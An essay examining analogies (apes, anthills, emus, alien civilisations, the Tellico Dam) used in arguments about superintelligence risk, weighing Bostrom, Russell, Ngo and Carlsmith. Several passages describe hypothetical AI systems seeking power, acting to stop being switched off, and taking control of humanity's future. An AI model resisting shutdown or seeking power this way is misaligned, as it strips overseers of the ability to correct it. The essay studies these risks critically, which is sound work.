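# Comparisons with apes, ants and alien civilisations in arguments about superior intelligence

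## What the comparisons claim and how an argument from analogy works

Writers on artificial intelligence and on extraterrestrial life often ask how people would fare beside a superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet watched such a mind deal with people, so these writers reason from cases that they know better. Six comparisons recur:

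- Gorillas and chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival depends largely on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the name "gorilla problem" for the question whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking imagined an engineer who bears ants no ill will and floods an anthill anyway, because it stands where the water has to go.
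- People don't trade with ants, and a superintelligence might have as little reason to trade with people.
- Ants that live beside a road have no idea what it is, and the builders may never have given the ants a thought.
- If a more advanced civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would presumably start preparing at once. Some writers ask why the prospect of superintelligent machines should call for less.
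- Astronomers have found no trace of alien civilisations. One explanation is that something nearly always stops life before it spreads between the stars, an obstacle that the economist Robin Hanson named the Great Filter.

The last of these starts from the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that alien civilisations are common and the absence of any sign of them. The others mostly concern a stronger mind and what it wants. An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or other people want. Such a conflict could arise from indifference, which means giving another party's welfare little or no weight without wishing it harm. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, found that nearly all scientifically informed accounts of the danger dismiss the robot uprising seen in films and focus on indifference instead. The danger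 also does not require a machine with feelings. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point to chess programs as proof that a system can pursue goals without being conscious.

An instrumental goal, such as energy, space or security, is something wanted because it helps achieve other aims. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Carlsmith works from the hypothesis that sufficiently capable planning agents will by default have instrumental reasons to seek power, since power helps with so many objectives.

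### Butler, Turing and Good

The comparison with animals predates the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He wrote that people depend on their livestock and on the whole treat it kindly, and he expected machines to treat people the same way because they would depend on people to breed, feed and repair them. It's hard to tell how much of this he meant, since the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine.

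Alan Turing took up the theme in two talks in 1951. In a BBC broadcast that May, he said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, and that the species would feel humbled even if it kept the machine subservient by switching off the power at the right moments. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which he said troubles nobody because people have lived with them for so long without seeing their intelligence rise much. He considered the machines a nearer prospect, almost certainly less than a thousand years off if they came at all. In the other talk, he said that machines would probably soon outstrip human powers once they could think, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Historians disagree about how far he was joking.

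Turing said little about how the machines would get so far ahead, but the statistician Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

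An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often drop the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In an earlier paper, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the machines could lead to either utopia or extermination, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

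Good derives his prediction from a definition and a premise about machine design. He makes no comparison with animals, so a reader can assess the argument without deciding how closely a computer resembles an ape. Butler's forecast that machines will treat people kindly, however, depends on how closely machines resemble farmers.

### How to judge an analogy

In an argument from analogy, someone infers that because two cases are alike in some respects, they are also alike in another. The known case is called the source and the unknown case the target. In the anthill comparison, the source is the relation between humans and ants, and the target is the relation between a superintelligence and humans.

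The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table with a column for each case, a layout that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* adopts. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns. Vertical relations hold within a column, and the important ones connect the features of a case with its outcome. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but apart from the sunlight they do little to explain why Earth is inhabited, and the list leaves out water and air.

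Suppose someone's terrier fell ill after eating a bar of chocolate. The owner would be right to keep chocolate away from a neighbour's spaniel, because spaniels, like terriers, are slow to break down theobromine, the compound in chocolate that poisons dogs. Now suppose someone else feeds the spaniel chocolate because the children eat it and come to no harm. The children are safe because the human body clears theobromine fairly quickly, but a dog's body doesn't, so the inference fails however much else children and dogs have in common.

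Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy in science:

1. The two cases share observable properties.
2. In the source, the relation between the shared features and the outcome is causal, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source.

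The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers all three requirements too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy from rectangles to boxes, even though no causes are involved. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He proposed an experiment to see whether metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. Which properties count as essential also depends on the conclusion that someone wants to draw.

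Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replaces Hesse's list with two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the further feature. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens the inference, and it is critical if the target lacks something that the connection in the source depends on. The difference in how children and dogs process theobromine is the critical disanalogy between them.

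Counting likenesses isn't enough to judge an argument from analogy, because a likeness can count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But according to the entry, the ancient planet is the better candidate because cold hinders life.

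Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. It is therefore a poor objection to say only that computers are nothing like apes, or people nothing like ants. A critic has to name a difference that stops the relation from holding in both cases.

Butler's letter offers a test case for Bartha's conditions. In the source case, people look after animals because they depend on them. Even there, dependence is a weak guarantee of good treatment, since Butler's examples of well-treated animals include sheep and cattle that people eat. In the target case, the connection holds only as long as machines need people to make and repair them. Butler recognised this limit and allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. Good's machine designs its successors,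 which removes part of the dependence. A machine that could also run the mines and factories would no longer depend on people, so Butler's reason for expecting kindness would no longer apply.

A sound analogy may make a conclusion more probable, or it may only show that the conclusion deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with structures similar to morphine's, and saw that one of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S. Only morphine was known to do that. He guessed that meperidine would also dull pain. The analogy was a good reason to test the guess, and tests on animals and eventually on people confirmed it.

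Nobody can run the corresponding test on a superintelligence before one exists, so arguments about superintelligence have to rely more on their comparisons than Schaumann relied on his, with less knowledge of what they are describing. Reid's argument had similar limitations, and logicians disagreed about it. Susan Stebbing thought it suggestive because its conclusion was modest. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew too little about the other planets.

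### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

Writers and readers often run together four things that the comparisons might establish:

- The stronger mind controls the weaker one's fate.
- The stronger mind harms the weaker one as a side effect of doing something else.
- The stronger mind does not notice the weaker one.
- The stronger mind destroys the weaker one.

A stronger party can control a weaker one and still treat it well. A zookeeper decides what happens to a gorilla and may also be devoted to it, and Butler imagined a whole civilisation with this kind of relationship. A writer who argues that control will lead to harm therefore also needs a claim about what the stronger party wants.

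A stronger party harms a weaker one as a side effect only when its projects use space or materials that the weaker party needs and it gives the weaker party's welfare too little weight to change its plans. This can happen even when the stronger party is paying attention. An engineer may survey a site, mark the anthill on the map and flood it anyway. A creature that nobody notices may be left in peace for as long as nobody wants its land. The road comparison doesn't specify whether the road runs over the nest or past it, which is the point that matters most to people, so anyone who uses the comparison has to say which they mean.

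The claim of destruction is the most demanding of the four claims. A reservoir may drown one colony while ants as a group survive. A writer who argues from the anthill to human extinction assumes either that humanity corresponds to the single colony or that the machine's projects would cover most of the planet. Either assumption may be right, but the ant comparison doesn't establish it. The Fermi paradox bears on destruction more directly, though it doesn't necessarily involve a stronger mind, since a civilisation might destroy itself.

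Apes under human control and ants beside a road are evidence for different claims. Logic textbooks commonly say that several analogies for the same conclusion are stronger than one, but anyone who combines these two has to show that they bear on a common claim.

### Evidence and illustration

Any of the comparisons can be used as evidence for a claim or as an illustration of it. As evidence, the comparison is the reason for believing the claim. For example, a writer might argue that people control the fate of gorillas because people are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than people would control our fate. An illustration helps the reader picture a claim that the writer has argued for on other grounds. Teachers use analogy this way when they explain an unfamiliar subject, such as electricity, through a familiar one, as Gentner's article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science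 describes.

One way to tell whether a comparison is an argument or an illustration is to remove it and see whether any reason for the conclusion remains. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation for research on AI risk, held that the plausible danger comes from competition, because human survival requires scarce resources that AI systems may have other uses for. This reasoning doesn't depend on a comparison with ants, so a writer who accepts it and then mentions an anthill is using the anthill as an illustration.

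A critical disanalogy defeats a comparison offered as evidence. If the comparison only illustrates an argument, the disanalogy shows at most that the illustration is misleading, and the critic still has to answer the argument itself. More modestly, a comparison can also refute a generalisation, even when the things compared have little in common. If someone maintains that only a hostile agent does serious harm, a single anthill flooded by people who have nothing against ants is a counterexample. It doesn't show how often such harm happens, or whether it would happen to people.

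Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, describes arguments from analogy as much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and typical of fields that people don't yet understand well enough for anything more definitive. Superintelligence is such a field, which is a reason to keep using the comparisons but also to draw only modest conclusions from them.

Carlsmith handles the two uses with some care. He reports the argument that the fate of chimpanzees lies in human hands because of a difference in intelligence, calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight", and keeps it as background to a general caution about building agents more intelligent than people. His estimate of the risk comes from a separate chain of six premises, with 2070 as the horizon:

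1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage.
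5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. None of the premises is about apes, so someone could accept all six and still think the chimpanzee comparison worthless. Even if the comparison is compelling, it leaves open whether safe systems are so much harder to build.

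## Gorillas and chimpanzees under human control

The comparison with apes has the strongest factual basis of the six. Nobody disputes that people could wipe out gorillas, or that gorillas could not wipe out people. Writers disagree about why, and about whether the same reason would apply to machines.

### The argument and its premises

The best-known version of the comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the summary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on the Oxford Martin School's website, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but people are dominant because they have cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way. In a talk transcribed by Digitalcast, Bostrom made the same point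 about chimpanzees, which he described as about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man.

This version stops at dependence and leaves open what the machines would do with their power.

In a passage from chapter 5 of *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. He thinks gorillas would take a very negative view of the result if they could express one: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He attributes human control over other species to intelligence.

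In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the danger to engineers' usual practice of giving an AI system a fixed objective and leaving it to work out the rest. People can't specify everything they care about completely and correctly, so a very capable system would pursue an objective with something important missing. It would also act to stop anyone from switching it off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) explains that it would need no will to live to do this, since a machine that is off will fail at whatever objective it has.

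The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Ngo thought the usual statements of the argument relied on vague concepts, and he divided it into premises that he could defend one at a time. Put together, the three versions run roughly as follows:

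1. Humans control what happens to other species far more than any other species does.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
4. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
5. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
6. So those systems will gain control of humanity's future, and people will not like what they do with it.

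Bostrom needs only the first three statements for his summary, because he concludes only that our fate would depend on the machines. Russell adds the conflict of goals and a reason to expect it. He largely assumes agency, because he regards AI as the design of agents, which he defines as entities that perceive and act. Ngo makes agency a separate premise and gives two reasons for it in the conclusion to his report: many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and a goal learned on small tasks will sometimes generalise into a larger one. He expects misalignment by default because human desires are complicated and developers' tools for shaping a system's goals are inadequate.

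Only the first two premises are about animals. So facts about apes can support or undermine the claim that a more intelligent party ends up in control, but they can't show that AI systems will have goals of their own or that those goals will be bad for people. Someone might accept everything about gorillas in Bostrom's summary and still expect a superintelligence to only answer questions.

### Does intelligence explain human dominance?

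One objection to the premise that intelligence gives people their control over other species is that the premise has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than a human. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would make no sense to call people smarter than chimpanzees either. He thinks this does little to help the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

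The reply works against Kelly, but it makes the premise harder to state precisely. If chimpanzees outdo people at some mental tasks, then only some mental abilities matter for control. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins 2016), a review of a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes two contests that chimpanzees often win. When ten digits flash on a screen and disappear, a trained chimpanzee will often recall their order better than a person. In matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match, chimpanzees can settle faster than people on the strategy that game theory recommends. Collins questions whether people really have no advantage over chimpanzees in raw brain power, but does not pursue the point in the review.

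Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, made a much broader comparison of young children and apes. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, and the researchers wanted to know what the extra tissue is for. If it improves thinking in general, young children should beat apes by about the same margin at every kind of task. The researchers favoured what they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to absorb what their group already knows. If so, children who have not yet started school should be about level with apes at dealing with objects and well ahead at dealing with other minds.

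The team gave the same battery of 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in sanctuaries and a care centre, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of which cup hid a reward as the experimenter moved the cups around, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, use a person's cues to find hidden food, and work out what someone was trying and failing to do. The battery took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days.

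On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. The chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children did better at the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74 per cent of the time and both kinds of ape between 33 and 36 per cent. The children were ahead on five of the six social tasks.

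These results are evidence against the idea that people start life with a general mental advantage over apes. They are weaker evidence about adults, who are the people that control the fate of other species. Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, points out that people get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes do not. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because both children and apes had to read the gaze and gestures of a human experimenter.

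In a follow-up, *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons. Monkeys have smaller brains than apes for their size, yet their results were largely comparable. Chimpanzees did better than macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and in none of the social tasks. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the battery may underestimate animals' abilities and the differences between species, because its designers built it around skills specific to humans. Ravens did about as well as great apes in a later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either the battery misses much of what separates these animals, or brain size is a poor guide to what it measures. In both cases, it would be a mistake to read the scores as ranking general intelligence.

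### Accumulated culture

Henrich goes further than Herrmann and colleagues. He argues that what people learn from one another, rather than intelligence, explains the success of humans relative to other apes. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members became stranded at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. They couldn't fish or hunt well enough to live. They had seen local people make bread from nardoo, an aquatic fern that is indigestible and toxic unless properly prepared, but they failed to reproduce the process of grinding, leaching and heating it. Aboriginal Australians had lived on the continent for some 60,000 years, and Henrich says any local adolescent could have done what the explorers could not. Carlsmith similarly says that in many environments, a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee.

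Henrich's other main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the mainland around 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their toolkit had only about 24 items. People across the strait in Victoria had almost all of the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, sewn bark canoes and several kinds of net. Over the millennia, the Tasmanians had lost, or never developed, bone tools, fishing spears and clothing for cold weather. Henrich thinks useful knowledge was lost because each generation had fewer people to learn from, and that innate differences are an unlikely explanation.

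Tasmania and the mainland may have differed in many ways besides the number of people, so Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna tried to reproduce the effect in a laboratory. A hundred people, divided into "generations", used a complicated image editor to copy a picture. Each could leave up to two pages of advice for the next generation, and the experimenters paid them partly according to how well their students did. Some participants could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, every participant with five teachers was more skilled than every participant with one. In a second experiment, which began with experts, skill declined more slowly in the groups with more teachers and settled at a higher level.

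The participants in both versions had similar ability, so the number of teachers probably explains the difference. But they were all humans who could read two pages of advice, so the experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees with five teachers each would learn to use an image editor. Culture needs minds that can copy accurately and explain, and Henrich himself believes that human brains grew larger because larger ones were better at storing and passing on what others had discovered.

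Simulations suggest that the two factors work together. In *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, Miu and Morgan (2020) varied how intelligent the members of an artificial population were and how they learned. On hard tasks, the best populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who rarely invented anything and mostly recombined what was already known. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* reports a related view from the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They hold that a population applying fairly weak intelligence to a problem for generations can produce something far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

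People with brains about as large as ours have lived in Africa for some 300,000 years. For most of that time, they could hardly have decided the fate of gorillas as a whole, even if they hunted some of them. Guns, roads, mines and a far larger population gave people that power much later.

Some of the disagreement with Bostrom is about what "intelligence" means. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that fairly minor changes in the brain allowed people to think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations. Carlsmith's use of "intelligence" also covers learning, communicating and cooperating against a background of inherited culture and technology. Henrich's evidence is therefore consistent with a weaker form of the premise, that people control other species because human minds allow very large numbers of people to build up knowledge together.

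The reason humans dominate other apes affects what a machine would have to surpass to dominate humans. One system smarter than any person might put humanity in the position of the gorillas if individual cleverness were enough. But if dominance comes from accumulated knowledge, the system, or a population of such systems, would have to compete with what billions of people know and can do together.

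### Could AI systems accumulate knowledge in the same way?

In some respects, AI systems could pass on knowledge much more easily than people do. Carlsmith notes that developers can copy and edit artificial systems far more easily than brains, and that these systems can also share information more easily. Each generation of children needs many years to learn what its parents know, but a copy of a trained system starts with everything the original had learned. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning among AI systems and the ability of these systems to improve one another to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

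Russell expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all human knowledge and skills, so the machines would not have to repeat the 60,000 years that Aboriginal Australians spent learning about their continent. In the same 2022 essay, he listed the cumulative use of knowledge in learning among the areas that still needed conceptual breakthroughs. He also described the language systems of the time as brittle, even though they could process thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read. He treated the learning problem as one to solve on the way to general-purpose AI, rather than as a permanent limit.

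Henrich's evidence suggests two difficulties that copying alone would not remove. The first is that his groups did better with more teachers partly because those teachers had learned different things. A thousand identical copies could do a thousand times the work, but they would start with the same ideas and mistakes, and would need different experiences before they had much to teach one another. The second is that a record of what people do may leave out something essential. Burke and Wills saw nardoo being made into bread and still couldn't live on it. The paper on human life history describes a similar problem with bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Preparation can make it edible, but a cook who skipped the tedious steps might not discover the harm for years, because even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious damage over the long term.

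Neither difficulty looks fundamental. Copies of a system can do different work, and systems that run their own experiments can fill gaps in the written record. The cultural explanation weakens the inference that a clever machine would be a powerful one, but it also suggests that machines might eventually gain an advantage by sharing knowledge better than people do. If a fairly small change in the ability to share knowledge was enough to separate people from other apes, a much larger change could have very large effects.

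### What has happened to the apes

Gorilla populations have fared very differently from one another, although the argument usually treats "the gorillas" as a single case. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which maintains the main global list of threatened species, assesses the populations separately.

Mountain gorillas live in two areas of forest on the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the early 1980s about 250 remained in the Virunga mountains, the larger of the two areas. Censuses completed by 2018 put the total for both areas at more than 1,000, and that year the IUCN moved the subspecies from Critically Endangered to Endangered. Rangers follow many groups every day and remove snares, vets treat sick and injured animals in the forest, and tourists pay a great deal to see the gorillas.

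Grauer's gorillas live further west in the same part of Congo. Researchers estimated their population at about 16,900 in the mid-1990s and 3,800 two decades later. Later surveys covered more of the forest and raised the second estimate to about 6,800, still a fall of around 60 per cent. The IUCN lists them as Critically Endangered. Civil war filled the region with weapons, and people at remote mining camps hunted gorillas for meat.

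Western chimpanzees, which live between Senegal and Ghana, declined by about 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, and the IUCN has listed them as Critically Endangered since 2016. Perhaps 50,000 remain. Farmers have cleared much of their forest, and mines and roads break up what is left. Hunters and disease also kill them.

All three populations depend on people. Even the mountain gorillas, which are recovering, did nothing to bring about the patrols or veterinary care and could do nothing to keep them if the money ran out. The other two cases come closer to destruction, although neither population has died out and hardly anyone wants it to. People who shoot gorillas for food kill them deliberately, while a farmer who clears a forest may have no interest in chimpanzees and harms them as a side effect, as in the anthill comparison.

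The number of mountain gorillas has grown while the number of Grauer's gorillas has collapsed. People are equally far ahead of both in intelligence, so that gap can't explain why their fates differed. The difference comes from what the people nearby wanted, how badly they needed food or money, and whether anyone could enforce the law.

No single decision determines whether gorillas survive, so it is also misleading to say that people "allow" them to. Killing gorillas is illegal in every country where Grauer's and mountain gorillas live. Nobody in particular chose the decline of Grauer's gorillas, and the people who opposed it could not stop it. If there were many powerful AI systems with different goals, people might be in a similar position, with some systems protecting them and others using up what they need.

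### Carlsmith's objections

One of Carlsmith's objections to the chimpanzee argument is that greater intelligence is not enough for control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice.

A defender of the argument could reply that control requires passing a threshold. Chimpanzees never developed farming, industry or weapons, so their lead over mice gave them no way to affect mice everywhere. People passed the threshold, and a superintelligence presumably would too. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the gorilla a less exact precedent. Unlike gorillas, people could try to study their opponent's plans, form alliances, commit sabotage or threaten retaliation. The relation between two parties that both have technology looks more like a conquest such as Cortés's than like the relation between a ranger and a gorilla, unless the gap between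 the minds became so wide that human plans had no effect.

Carlsmith also observes that human control over other species has limits. People have fought rats and mosquitoes for centuries and still live with both. They have much more easily endangered large animals that breed slowly, such as apes. A gorilla usually has one baby at a time and waits about four years before the next. Humans also breed slowly, but there are more than eight billion of them and they live almost everywhere. The record of other species doesn't make clear whether their slow breeding or their numbers and range would matter more.

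Carlsmith's most important objection, in his view, is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of the processes that produce AI systems and give them power. The summary of Bostrom's book similarly says that people have the advantage of making the first move. In Bartha's terms, this difference may be a critical disanalogy. Gorillas had no say in what humans would want. If the outcome depends on what the stronger party wants, as the two populations of gorillas suggest, a weaker party that could choose the stronger one's goals might have little to fear.

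Russell's own proposal relies on people being able to design the machines, whereas the ancestors of gorillas had no such control over what humans became. According to a Cato Institute review of *Human Compatible*, he would build machines whose only purpose is to achieve what people want. They would start out uncertain what this is and learn about it from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because it can take someone reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome.

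Control over a process may not give people control over its result. Carlsmith calls it a substantial further question whether people will have enough control to get the outcomes they want. Ngo warns developers against treating a training objective as a specification of the goal that a system will end up with. He sees the objective as an imprecise tool for shaping the system's motives. Dog breeders control which animals mate, yet they have produced breeds that struggle to breathe. Because people design AI, the fate of humans can't be inferred directly from the fate of gorillas. But this doesn't show that the design will succeed, and judging whether it will requires evidence about how training works rather than about apes.

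Carlsmith remains worried for a reason that relies much less on the comparison. Intelligent agents can transform their surroundings to pursue their objectives, and the effect of humans on the planet shows how far this can go. He considers the development of human abilities a force of unprecedented power in Earth's history. If people release much more of that force through agents more intelligent than themselves, it seems reasonable to expect dramatic effects and to wonder how well anyone could control them.

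He adds that such agents would differ from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. An agent whose goals conflict with human goals might do both. This argument uses humans as an example of what intelligent agents can do to a planet, and it doesn't require machines to relate to people exactly as people relate to apes. That makes it more robust than the gorilla argument but also vaguer, since it supports caution without showing how likely a bad outcome is.

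### The cat and the emus

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski used comic counterexamples to dispute the link between intelligence and control. In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk, he imagined Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein's intelligence would not help him, so he would have to use force, and the cat might resist effectively. Cegłowski concluded that even an AI system with a body could have trouble making people obey it.

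Most cats that resist the carrier still get to the vet, because their owners can use food, towels and closed doors, and can try again the next day. A single act of obedience is also a poor measure of control, since a cat that avoids the carrier still lives where its owner chose, eats what its owner buys and will probably never have kittens if its owner has decided against them. The claim in the gorilla argument is that people largely determine what happens to gorillas, which can be true even though gorillas don't obey people.

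Cegłowski's example is also weakened by the fact that cats, unlike people, don't understand arguments, promises or threats, which is partly why they are hard to persuade. A clever machine would therefore have ways of influencing people that Einstein lacked with his cat. The example is still a fair warning against treating intelligence as a kind of magic, because a system that can't move anything, pay anyone or talk to anyone has no way to turn its intelligence into control.

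Cegłowski's other example is a real event, the Australian army's 1932 campaign against emus, which he counts as a victory for the birds. Some 20,000 emus were damaging wheat crops in Western Australia, and in November the army sent soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The emus scattered into small groups and were very hard to hit. The soldiers withdrew in December after claiming just under 1,000 kills, or about one for every ten rounds fired.

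The emus did win that contest, which shows that a far more intelligent opponent can choose a bad method and give up. But Australia had used only two machine guns, a small fraction of the force available to it. The authorities later relied on bounties, and in six months of 1934 hunters claimed payment for more than 57,000 emus. Farmers also put up fences. Hunters and settlers had already wiped out the emus of King Island, Kangaroo Island and Tasmania during the nineteenth century, without an army.

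The mainland emus survived because they had most of a continent to disperse into, and because the farmers mainly wanted them out of the wheat. Once fences kept them out, few people had any reason to pursue them. Humans are at least as widely dispersed as emus. How much this would protect humans from a superintelligence depends on whether it took only some of the land or, like the settlers on the islands, left them nowhere else to go.

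## An anthill in a flood zone: harm without malice

Stephen Hawking's example is an anthill in the path of a hydroelectric project. Nobody in it has anything against the ants, whereas the farmers of Western Australia wanted to be rid of the emus. Hawking gave the example in October 2015, in a Reddit question session, after a teacher asked how to answer students who picture the danger of AI as an evil machine from the *Terminator* films. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking asked his readers not to put humanity in the ants' position.

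Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told almost the same story that month. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he asks the journalist David Pogue whether he would stamp on an ant on the pavement for fun, and Pogue says no. Tegmark then asks him to imagine being the engineer in charge of a hydroelectric plant, who discovers the anthill just before turning the water on. Tegmark says the ants come to harm because the engineer's goals don't match theirs and the engineer is more powerful.

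Neither story explains why an AI system would need anything that people have. Hawking gave a reason in another answer, arguing that an AI system would probably seek survival and resources because they would help it achieve its other goals. The anthill only illustrates this argument, which he credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

### When a stronger party spares a weaker one

The engineer wants to generate electricity, and her reservoir has to fill a valley where ants live. The ants can't stop her or get out of the way. She could save them by moving the nest or lowering the water level, but they don't matter enough to her to justify doing either.

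This can be written as a condition. Let *S* be the weaker party's stake, meaning what it will lose if the plan goes ahead. Let *C* be what the stronger party gives up by sparing it. Let *w* be the weight that the stronger party gives to the weaker party's losses, compared with equal losses of its own. Then the stronger party spares the weaker one only if

*w* × *S* > *C*

A weight of 1 means the engineer minds the ants' losses as much as her own, a weight of 0 means she doesn't mind them at all, and a negative weight would mean malice.

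Suppose that drowning the colony would count as a loss of $100,000 if the engineer gave the ants full weight, and that moving the nest costs $500. (The first figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows how to price an anthill.) If she gives the ants a thousandth of full weight, their loss counts as $100 and she floods them. If she gives them a hundredth, it counts as $1,000 and she moves the nest. The threshold is *C*/*S*, the cost of moving the nest divided by the ants' loss at full weight, which here is one in two hundred.

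If the weight stays at one in a thousand but a naturalist offers to move the nest for $50, the engineer accepts, although she cares no more about ants than before. If the nest can't be moved and the only remedy is a lower reservoir, which would cost $2 million, the colony drowns even when she gives it full weight. So this kind of harm doesn't require indifference, although indifference makes it much more likely.

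If the stronger party gives no weight to the weaker party's interests, it will destroy the weaker party, or let it be destroyed, whenever sparing it requires any sacrifice. If the weight is tiny but positive, the outcome depends on how large the sacrifice is. The stronger party may also benefit from keeping the weaker one around, for example through trade.

The condition assumes that the stronger party compares costs and losses. People sometimes follow a rule instead, and the United States once had such a rule for dams.

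### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the US government, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It hoped the reservoir would attract development to the shoreline and generate enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. In August 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found a previously undescribed species in the river, a three-inch fish called the snail darter. Its population of 10,000 to 15,000 appeared to live only in the stretch that the reservoir would cover. Four months later, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which ordered federal agencies not to jeopardise any species on the government's endangered list. The government added the snail darter in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued.

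The trial judge found that the dam would probably threaten the species' existence, but he refused to stop it. The project was about 80 per cent complete, and abandoning it would waste some $53 million of the $78 million already spent. He thought it absurd that a court might have to keep a finished dam from being filled because someone had found an endangered species the day before. His hypothetical is close to the one Tegmark later imagined.

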